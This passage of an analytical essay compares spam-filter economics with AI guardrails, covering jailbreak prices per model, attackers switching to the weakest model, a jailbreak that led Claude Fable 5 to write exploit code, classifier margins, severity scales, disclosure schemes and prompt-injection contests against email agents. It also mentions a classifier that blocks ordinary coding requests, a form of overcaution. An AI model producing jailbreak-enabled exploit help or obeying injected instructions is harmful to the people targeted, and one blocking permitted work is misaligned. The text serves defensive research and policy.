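Kanich and colleagues think Storm's profit margin may have been thin enough for new defences to hurt it, but their figures also allow for a more resilient business. They estimate that their machines handled about 1.5% of Storm, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's commission at about $1.75 million a year if it ran continuously. Halving delivery would have left about $875,000, probably still enough to pay three programmers. These amounts are very uncertain because the 1.5% is an estimate and there were only 28 purchases, a count that chance alone could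 have put anywhere from about 19 to 40.

The researchers also warn against applying Storm's sales rate to other spam. They cite a 2003 newspaper report about a spammer who made about one sale per 2,800 messages advertising a herbal stimulant. That is more than 4,000 times Storm's rate, so a filter that made Storm's pharmacy campaign unprofitable might have had little effect on this spammer.

The best filters' test scores did not reveal that Storm's spam was still finding customers. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send its spam to test accounts at three large email providers. Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. Given how many of Storm's targets used each provider, only about 1,100 pharmacy messages would have reached inboxes at the three providers combined. Even if all of them had led to clicks, they would explain only about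 a tenth of the 10,522 visits. The other visitors must have used mailboxes with weaker filters or clicked on messages in their junk folders.

### Cutting off the botnets

On November 11, 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Several major botnets were controlled from servers at McColo, and spam dropped immediately.

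Reports of how far spam had dropped ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. It suspects that the lowest figures came from people who counted only the spam that got past such lists.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found support for this in the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After the shutdown, the spam that blocklists caught fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Spam to nonexistent addresses, which is also easy to reject, fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000.

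A filter's score can therefore get worse while its users become better off. Suppose a blocklist catches 600,000 of a million spam messages before a shutdown and 160,000 of 400,000 afterwards. Its miss rate rises from 40% to 60%, but it misses 240,000 messages instead of 400,000.

*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that, according to Google, spam began to rise again after two weeks and was back to its old level by the second half of March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that volume had recovered, although 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction. Google's researchers thought spammers were building botnets that would be harder to shut down in the same way. Spammers had lost a few months of income and had to rebuild, but apparently they still expected future earnings to outweigh both.

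### Three banks

Shutting down part of a spammer's operation does more damage if that part is hard to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues measure the damage as the cost of a replacement plus the income lost in the meantime. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced the companies behind the advertised sites. They also made more than 100 purchases to find out which banks received the payments.

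| What the spammer needs | How concentrated it was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | One registrar had sold almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | The largest host served just over 10% | $5 to $200 per thousand hacked computers |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% | Days or weeks, with some income held back as security |

The percentages refer to the spam-advertised pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and software in the study. The researchers didn't buy from every site, so they assumed that all sites in the same sales programme used the same bank. They found only two exceptions among their purchases.

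One proposal was for American banks to refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar, by making test purchases and complaining about the accounts that received the money. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that a focused campaign had devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Pharmacies suffered less, in part because the campaign against them was less careful. Some closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, while the survivors developed countermeasures.

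According to Krebs on Security (2012), the researchers noticed that accounts generally went out of use within a month of a complaint. Merchants might have abandoned some of them anyway, but many had been in use for a long time before the complaint, so coincidence is unlikely.

Closing a merchant's account doesn't change a spam filter's miss rate, but it can cut the spammer's profit per sale to almost nothing. The campaign then fails even if every message gets through. Someone who compared only filter scores before and after the complaints would have missed the most effective measure against counterfeit software.

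### Small gains and large costs

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The costs include wasted time, missed messages and spending on spam prevention. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes their estimate that mail servers need more than five times the capacity they would need without spam.

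The ratio of about 100 to 1 is rough. It compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would raise it. The working paper by Reiley and Rao (2012) gives the same ratio for spammers' profits, although profits must be smaller than revenue. It puts the ratio at three times the one for car theft.

A defence can stop spammers by imposing far less than $20 billion in costs on them, because they are only competing for $200 million a year. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year* quotes Rao and Reiley's conclusion that raising merchants' costs could make many campaigns unprofitable at the going rate of $20 to $50 per million emails.

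A company deciding how much to spend on an AI guardrail should consider the harm an attack could do, but to predict whether anyone will attack, it has to consider what the attacker would gain. A jailbreak that could cause millions of dollars of damage may be worth only a few hundred dollars to the attacker.

### Who would pay $14,000?

A fraudster who wants an AI model to write convincing scam messages weighs cost against income, much as a spammer does. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and would bring in an extra $3,000 a month. The fraudster would need almost five months to recover the cost, so the attack isn't worthwhile if the company usually patches such jailbreaks within a month or two. But selling copies to 100 other people for $200 each would bring in $20,000, which more than covers the cost.

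Curious hobbyists may gain only satisfaction and some reputation. Few would pay $14,000 for that, and some wouldn't pay $58. But if they enjoy the search, the hours they spend are part of the reward, so a price in dollars is a poor guide to what they will do. They can also help other attackers by publishing what they find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, says that the building blocks of some working jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

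A state would hardly notice $14,000. It can also hire experts and run its own models. A guardrail might delay a state or increase its risk of exposure, but the price of finding a jailbreak won't stop it.

For someone set on mass harm, V can't sensibly be given a dollar value, and almost no cost would convince them that the attempt isn't worth it. A barrier can still stop them if it requires more money, skill or time than they have. A lone attacker might not have $14,000, but an organised group probably would. Some attackers would also get lucky and succeed for far less than the average cost. A company can accept that risk with fraudsters, who each do limited damage, but it's much harder to accept when a single success could kill many people.

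So a $14,000 barrier matters mainly for small-time fraudsters and lone attackers with little money. This holds only if they also have little expertise, because a skilled attacker can spend less. FAR.AI calls its headline figures optimistic because they describe a low-effort attacker rather than an expert.

### The weakest model

An attacker may not need to break the best-protected model. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, attract attention or find one that complies. On this view, security depends heavily on the least protected of the leading models that attackers can reach.

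If the four models FAR.AI tested were equally useful to an attacker, an attack would cost $58, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5, which was the lowest of the four. Making Grok 4.5 as robust as Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise the cost of an attack to $278, while making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change it.

Storm also depended on weak filters, since most of its visitors can't have come from the inboxes of the three big providers. A good spam filter still protects its own users when spam gets through elsewhere, but one model's refusal doesn't protect the victims of an AI-assisted attack if another model gives the attacker equally good help.

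A stronger guardrail on a closed model may prevent very little if a model that anyone can download is good enough for the attacker's purpose. People can run these open models on their own computers, where the developer can't enforce a filter or close an account. Open models were also much quicker to jailbreak than closed ones in the AI Security Institute's tests.

The main reply is that models are not equally useful. If g is the guarded model and w is a weaker alternative, an attacker who expects to succeed with either will choose the guarded one only if:

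V(g) − C(g) > V(w) − C(w)

Suppose a fraudster could make $20,000 with the guarded model, which costs $14,200 to break, or $8,000 with a weaker one, which costs $58. The guarded model would leave a profit of $5,800 and the weaker one $7,942, so the fraudster uses the weaker one. The guardrail has reduced the fraudster's takings from $20,000 to $8,000 without stopping the fraud. If the fraudster could make $50,000 with the guarded model, the profit would be $35,800 and the fraudster would pay to break it.

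The guardrail is most valuable when the weaker model can't do the task at all. If only the guarded model can correct a crucial mistake in someone's plan for a weapon, a refusal leaves that person with no substitute. Some companies similarly compare a model with other available tools when they rate how serious a jailbreak is.

Which model is weakest can also depend on the kind of harm. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 obtained harmful information in every domain tested. But according to Timm and colleagues' technical report, the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so none of them was a cheap alternative there. An attacker might still find one outside those four, for example by getting access to Grok 4.3, which had weaker safeguards in biology than its successor.

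FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all leading models, made up of defences that some developers already use. This would raise the lowest price of an attack among the companies that adopted it, but it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Where the attackers went

Because attackers can switch models, a company can't measure deterrence from its own records alone. Suppose a company strengthens its guardrail and the number of people it catches attacking its model falls from 1,000 a month to 400. It may have deterred 600 people, or some of them may have found a method that it doesn't detect. If other companies see their combined number rise from 200 to 700 over the same month, most of the 600 have probably switched to those companies' models. That leaves about 100 who may have given up, though some may now be using a downloaded model, where no company would see them.

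## Durable protection

Protection is durable if it stays adequate over a stated period while attackers adapt. A guardrail that deters most attackers in July may deter few in September if somebody finds an easier way through. People who accept this definition can still disagree about which of two filters is more durable if they mean different things by "adequate".

### Five definitions

| Definition | One way to measure it | What the measure leaves out |
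|---|---|---|
| Few failures today | Miss rate or attack success rate at release | Everything that happens afterwards |
| Slow decline without updates | Time for an unchanged filter's miss rate to double | Repairs that a real operator would make |
| Quick repair after a breach | Days from the first working bypass until the operator closes it | The number of breaches and how bad they are |
| Attacker cost that stays ahead of defender cost | Cost of finding a bypass divided by the cost of closing it | Which side can better afford its costs |
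| Limited harm when a breach occurs | Harm per breach | How often breaches occur |

Most published figures measure how often safeguards fail at the time of testing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attack attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 tests, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who plans to rely on either model for a year also needs to know how fast those numbers will change.

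To measure how a filter declines without updates, testers keep an unchanged copy and try newer attacks on it, much as researchers did with SpamAssassin's ageing rules. Developers can repair a filter quickly only if they still control the system. The AI Security Institute points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the measures that keep its safeguards working over time become largely infeasible.

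FAR.AI's jailbreak prices, from $58 to over $14,200, cover only the attacker's costs. If finding a bypass costs the attacker $900 and closing it costs the defender $300, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 3. A ratio below 1 is a bad sign only if the defender will eventually run out of money or patience. If the costs later change to $500 and $1,000, the ratio falls to 0.5, but a large company could still close fifty bypasses a month for $50,000.

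Limiting harm is the reason for wanting the other four, but it is the hardest to measure because serious misuse is rare and the people responsible hide it. Operators therefore have to rely on the other measures or on someone's judgement of how much harm a breach could do.

### Two filters over six months

In an invented example, filter A misses 1% of attacks at release, and its miss rate doubles every month. Filter B misses 3% and stays there because its operator keeps retraining it:

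| Reading | Filter A | Filter A, average so far | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1% | 1.0% | 3% |
| After 1 month | 2% | 1.5% | 3% |
| After 2 months | 4% | 2.3% | 3% |
| After 3 months | 8% | 3.8% | 3% |
| After 4 months | 16% | 6.2% | 3% |
| After 5 months | 32% | 10.5% | 3% |

A misses fewer attacks than B on release day, but on average over all six readings it misses 3.5 times as many. The choice also depends on how long the filter will be in service. A is the better choice for an operator who plans to replace the filter after the third reading, because its average miss rate up to that point is only 2.3%.

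B is more durable only in some senses. Without updates, A declines more slowly than B if B's miss rate would double every two weeks. B may also be very expensive to retrain, while attackers spend little on each new bypass. If A guards a model too weak to help with anything dangerous, a 32% miss rate may cause less harm than a 3% miss rate on a more capable model.

### Ten short breaches or one long one

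Suppose in one year filter C has ten bypasses, each open for two days, and filter D has one, open for 60 days. C has ten times as many bypasses, but attackers can get through it on at most 20 days, compared with 60 for D.

Counting days open is a reasonable start, but the harm also depends on how much attackers use each bypass:

expected harm = Σ (days open × uses per day × harm per use)

If only the company and the researcher who reported it know about D's one bypass, nobody misuses it during the 60 days, and C's record is worse. The ranking also depends on how long an attack takes. An attacker who needs the model's help for three weeks can finish the work through D's bypass but not through any one of C's, while an attacker who needs a single afternoon has ten chances with C and only one with D.

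A safeguard can be exposed for much longer than the repair takes. If attackers find a bypass on March 1, a researcher reports it on April 10 and the company closes it on April 12, the repair takes two days but the exposure lasts 42. Averages can also mislead. If a company closes nine trivial bypasses in one day each but takes 60 days to close a universal jailbreak, its median repair time is one day.

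### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5's safeguards therefore determined whether the public could use the model's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before the launch.

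Researchers at Amazon reported a technique that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them. The export controls of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

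The breach was open to the public for at most three days, because withdrawing the model closed it. Anthropic announced the repair 18 days after the withdrawal, and users lost access for 19 days. A company that shut down its model after every breach would keep exposure very low, but its product would be unusable.

Anthropic's main defence is that the breach could do little harm. It tested weaker models and found that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

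This is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what they could have obtained. A technique that made Fable 5 find easy flaws might also have worked for harder ones that other models would miss. The comparison would also overstate the weaker models' ability if Anthropic gave them only the code it already knew was flawed. Anthropic's post doesn't describe how it ran the test.

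Outsiders have been more critical. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic had described a possible narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also notes that, by Anthropic's account, the AI Security Institute developed a single-turn jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30, so it presumably does not consider the Institute's jailbreak universal.

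Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object more generally that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to grade it too low, because admitting a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers.

Anthropic reports that one outside body, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The department had issued the export controls, so the Center had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

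### What 99% shows about the next technique

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block one technique and then reported how well it did so. The result is strong evidence that people who copy the Amazon researchers' technique will fail. Repeated attempts may not help them much either, because Anthropic says that when the classifier doesn't block an attempt, the model may give information too vague to be useful.

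The figure shows almost nothing about a technique that nobody has reported yet. For example, updates for other threats improved Sangfor's self-updating guardrail against a new jailbreak technique much less than the update that targeted that technique.

The extra false alarms suggest that the new classifier may be stricter about cybersecurity in general, which would probably help it block some future techniques too. It won't have this wider benefit if it has only learned to recognise the Amazon technique. Testers could check by running the old and new classifiers on attacks unrelated to that technique, first at their actual thresholds and then at thresholds that give both the same false alarm rate. If the new classifier does better only in the first comparison, the improvement comes from strictness and may not last, since Anthropic intends to reduce the false alarms.

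A series of repairs would provide better evidence than one. Red-teamers could measure how often each new technique gets past the classifier before anyone trains the classifier to block it. If five successive techniques succeeded 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 25% of the time, the repairs would appear to be helping against new techniques too. If all five succeeded about 90% of the time, each repair probably blocked only the technique it targeted. The red-teamers would have to include techniques that failed, because reported jailbreaks are mostly successes.

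### The safety margin

To decide what Fable 5 should block, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which both criminals and professional testers do.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging.

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, and this extra blocking is the safety margin.

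A margin protects against disguises that only partly work. For example, if a disguise lowers the score of a ransomware request from 0.9 to 0.6, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 lets the request through, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. To get past the stricter filter, attackers need a disguise that lowers the score by more than 0.4, which may take them longer to find. However, the stricter filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

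The margin also affects what counts as a failure. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, without reaching the core harmful behaviour. It classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor. More serious jailbreaks unlock one specific harmful behaviour or a whole class of them.

If red-teamers get 100 requests past a classifier and 95 of them are in the margin, reporting 100 bypasses exaggerates the danger. But a company could dismiss an embarrassing breach by deciding afterwards that it was in the margin. Anthropic published its detailed list of categories in July, so outsiders could not have used it to judge the June breach. Companies would address both problems by publishing the categories before they release a model and reporting bypasses separately for each category.

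### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic is also developing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), it focuses on a jailbreak's outcomes and impact instead of only on whether a jailbreak is possible. The draft for cybersecurity has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
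|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or remains confidential | Already public |

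A jailbreak can be easy to use and still give an expert hacker no new capabilities, because ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models and capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it because no repair is likely soon, so how long a breach will stay open affects the level only if they choose to count it.

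Adding the scores can produce strange rankings. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that gives experts powerful help with many kinds of attack, but is difficult and secret, could score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. One that gives slight help with a few tasks, but is easy and public, could score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. Assessors could correct this by raising the first jailbreak's level, but the final rating would then depend heavily on their judgement.

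CNAS proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth measures whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately. CNAS also proposes that US government agencies assess severity and meet developers monthly to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

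Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The system is modeled on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also looks for lessons in EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. Anthropic's draft contains no such forecast.

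### Why severity changes without a repair

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak's severity falls to zero even though nobody has fixed it. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the gain disappears once other tools provide the same capability.

This is a sensible way for a developer to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it can mislead anyone who uses it to track protection over time. If another company released an unguarded model as capable as Fable 5, the capability gain from every jailbreak of Fable 5 would fall to zero. Anthropic's record would improve, even though attackers would have an easier time. The scale measures what one jailbroken model adds to the tools attackers already have, so tracking protection over time also requires measuring how dangerous those tools are.

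Severity can also rise without any change to the model. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability but gets the full score once somebody publishes it. Severity ratings therefore need a date, and Anthropic's draft doesn't specify how often assessors should revise the ratings.

### Bounties and disclosure

A company can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, no other leading developer offers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google relies on feedback forms in its products because, it says, fixing such problems takes long-term work. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

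Participants in both weapons bounties must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's covers all jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", unless the company consents to publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy before a fix protects the public. After the fix, secrecy mainly prevents outsiders from learning how serious the jailbreak was and how long the company took to fix it. Participants may also be unable to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

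Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It sets no deadline for finishing a repair.

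Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt a practice from software security, in which researchers keep a flaw private for a limited period, traditionally a few months, and then publish it. An independent organisation would grade each report and notify every affected developer. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated software repairs in a similar way since 1988.

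A limit on how long jailbreaks can be kept secret would put pressure on companies to fix them, but a few months is a long time if criminals already have the jailbreak. Publishing repair times could also reward companies for ignoring reports, unless the times are measured from when a report arrives and include jailbreaks that are still unfixed.

### How long a repair can safely take

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to work out how quickly a developer must respond. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one, by researchers at the AI Security Institute and other organisations, concerns a hypothetical developer. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

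The developer first pays red-teamers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they take. It then estimates the annual risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attempts take longer:

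p_guarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q )

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests. E(r) is the extra time the attacker needs to get those requests past the safeguards.

Suppose an attack needs 300 requests, which take 30 days at ten a day, and the safeguards add 60 days. Of the ten people who begin an attempt each year, five would persist for 30 days but only one for 90. If those who finish succeed 10% of the time and nobody else succeeds, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 0.1. The developer also calculates the risk if it released no model, and subtracts that to find how much risk the model adds.

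The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release, updates its models every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets. If it predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still need time to finish their projects.

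Those three months have to cover both detecting the jailbreak and fixing it. A developer that needs a month to fix it has at most two months to notice it. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but a widely publicised one might attract more people and leave the developer less time.

The argument works only for slow attacks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to some faster threats, and they leave that problem open. For example, an attacker might use a jailbroken model to find a serious security flaw in one afternoon, and would still know about it after the developer had closed the jailbreak.

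### Which schemes set a date

Other schemes are less specific about time. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards, including the "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others effective.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
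5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The Institute recommends reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at release. Its summary leaves the interval to the developer.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues published with the leaderboard, requires a model to resist common jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks. In the July 2026 tests, a single universal jailbreak was enough for a model to fail. FAR.AI says that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing doesn't prove a model secure, partly because Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model and revise the standard periodically.

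A pass may mean less over time until the next revision, as with any fixed test set. FAR.AI says developers can easily patch the weaknesses this kind of test finds, and it gave the companies an unredacted report.

| Scheme | Fixed period | Duty to update | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons bug bounties | Some run for only one or two months | No guaranteed repair | None |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 disclosure programme | None | Immediate first response to the most severe jailbreaks | None |
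| Proposed disclosure system | A limited period of secrecy | Pressure from published repair times | Only for the secrecy |
| AI Security Institute's principles | Developer chooses | Regular reassessment | None |
| Example safety case | One month to correct a rising risk | Continuous testing and daily updates | None, but access may end if the risk stays too high |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | None | FAR.AI revises the standard and tests new models | None |

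Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process instead of a one-time certificate, which explains why theirs has no expiry date. The developer doesn't need an expiry date if testing really is continuous, but a single test result needs one because people can keep citing it after the attacks and the filter have changed.

Some policies set a schedule for reassessment. Under a sample safety policy by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the developer reassesses its whole framework at least once a year, and sooner after a material change. A year may be reasonable for a company's overall policy, but it is too long for a filter like A, which would miss 32% of attacks after five months.

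## How far lessons from spam apply to AI guardrails

Spam researchers spent years measuring filters against senders who kept changing their methods. AI companies could copy those methods, on the reasoning that a guardrail is also a filter with opponents who adapt, so what worked for spam should work again. That inference relies on six premises, all roughly true of spam:

1. Attackers learn whether they got through.
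2. Harm adds up over many items, so an average rate is meaningful.
3. Users supply labels.
4. People broadly agree on what counts as harmful.
5. The defender can update faster than attackers can.
6. The item that the filter judges is the item that does the harm.

Guardrails face several kinds of attacker, and the premises hold better for some than for others. In the case closest to spam, a fraudster uses a chatbot to write thousands of scam messages. In another, an attacker emails a prompt injection to an AI agent that reads a user's email and can send messages. In the case furthest from spam, one person wants instructions for a weapon that could kill many people.

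| Premise | Bulk fraud | Email agent | Weapon recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn whether they got through | Yes | Sometimes | They see an answer but may not know if it is right |
| Harm adds up | Mostly | Sometimes | No |
| Users supply labels | No, though victims might | Only if they notice | No |
| People agree on what is harmful | Mostly | Yes, about the agent's actions | Only in the clearest cases |
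| Defender updates faster | Often | Often | Not fast enough if one success is too many |
| The judged item does the harm | Nearly | No | No |

### Feedback to the attacker

Attackers get feedback faster from a chatbot than from a spam filter. A spammer had to open a Hotmail account and check the inbox to see whether a message got past the filter. Someone who asks a chatbot for a scam message finds out within seconds whether it will write one, and can reword the request if it refuses.

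An operator can sometimes withhold this feedback. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* describes how Facebook did so in 2011. A suspected phisher could still see their own messages on the site, but the intended victims could not. A chatbot's operator can't easily do the same, because the attacker is also the recipient. The operator could return deliberately useless answers, but users who set off a false alarm would get them too.

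Someone attacking an email agent often can't see what the agent does. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to send a message its user hadn't asked for. Participants never saw the assistant's replies, but the organisers told them which steps each attempt had passed, such as evading the detector, and didn't penalise failures. A real attacker of equal skill would probably need more attempts, unless they could practise on their own copy of the agent.

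A person seeking a weapon gets an answer immediately but may not have the expertise to check it. They might therefore stop at a wrong answer, whereas a tester with an answer key would keep trying until they got a correct one.

### When an average means something

Suppose fraudsters make 50,000 requests a month and a guardrail misses 4% of them. Cutting the miss rate to 2% stops another 1,000 requests and probably reduces the harm by about half. Even with fraud, some misses do more harm than others, since a fraudster can send one good template to 10,000 people. Counting victims would measure the harm better if the operator could find them.

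With weapons, a very small number of people could do nearly all the harm. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked chatbots about biological weapons, and that in several cases the models gave detailed instructions. Most of those users probably had neither the skill nor the intention to build one. Suppose 300 people ask in a year. Guardrail A misses three of them, all curious students, and guardrail B misses one, a trained biologist who has a laboratory and wants to hurt people. Guardrail B is much more dangerous, even though its miss rate is a third of A's.

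Expected harm is also an average, and Clymer and colleagues calculate it in their safety case. That is a sensible way to think about the risk, but the developer can't get the figure by counting missed items, the way a spam filter's operator can.

An average over items can also make a useful guardrail look pointless. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier whose defence increased its mistakes on ordinary images, so the defence was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Misuse of AI models is far rarer than that, so a guardrail judged by the same standard would seldom look worthwhile. The case for it depends on how much harm a single miss could do.

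In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accepted that language models might have become safer on average, but argued that worst-case protection had barely improved. The AI Security Institute's experts later needed much longer to break a newer system than an older one, but they still broke it, and an attacker may need only one success. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

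### Labels from people who want the attack to stop

Stein and colleagues name two advantages Facebook has over attackers, user feedback and a view of activity across the whole site. The feedback they used included explicit reports and indirect signs, such as rejected friend requests. Reports can reveal the items that a filter misses. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had got past every security layer at five companies over ten months. They had those messages because recipients had recognised and reported them.

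When a fraudster uses a chatbot, the victim never sees the conversation, so this premise fails even in the case closest to spam. An AI company could partly replace the missing labels by working with email providers. Suppose a provider passes on 500 scam messages that its users reported, and the company finds that its model wrote 40 of them. If the guardrail flagged 10 of those 40 conversations, its miss rate was 75%. That figure would come from real attacks, but it would cover only scams that victims noticed and that fraudsters sent without much rewriting.

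When an attack on an email agent succeeds, the user is the victim and may notice a strange message in the sent folder. The agent's log of its actions is a better source of evidence, because a reviewer can compare each action with what the user asked for. In the weapon case, nobody has a reason to report a successful attack, so the operator has to depend on red-teamers and bounties.

### Agreement about harm

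People don't completely agree about spam either. Facebook's engineers also dealt with real users who sent friend requests to strangers or passed on chain letters, and tried to educate them instead of treating them as attackers. Still, Rando and colleagues use spam as an example of a well-defined problem, in which the attacker succeeds if the filter classifies a spam message as safe.

Some researchers argue that a language model's free-form answers have no comparable definition of harm. For example, someone could ask a model to repeat a dangerous text that they already have. If a study counts the model's compliance as a jailbreak, the attack success rate rises even though the attacker has learned nothing.

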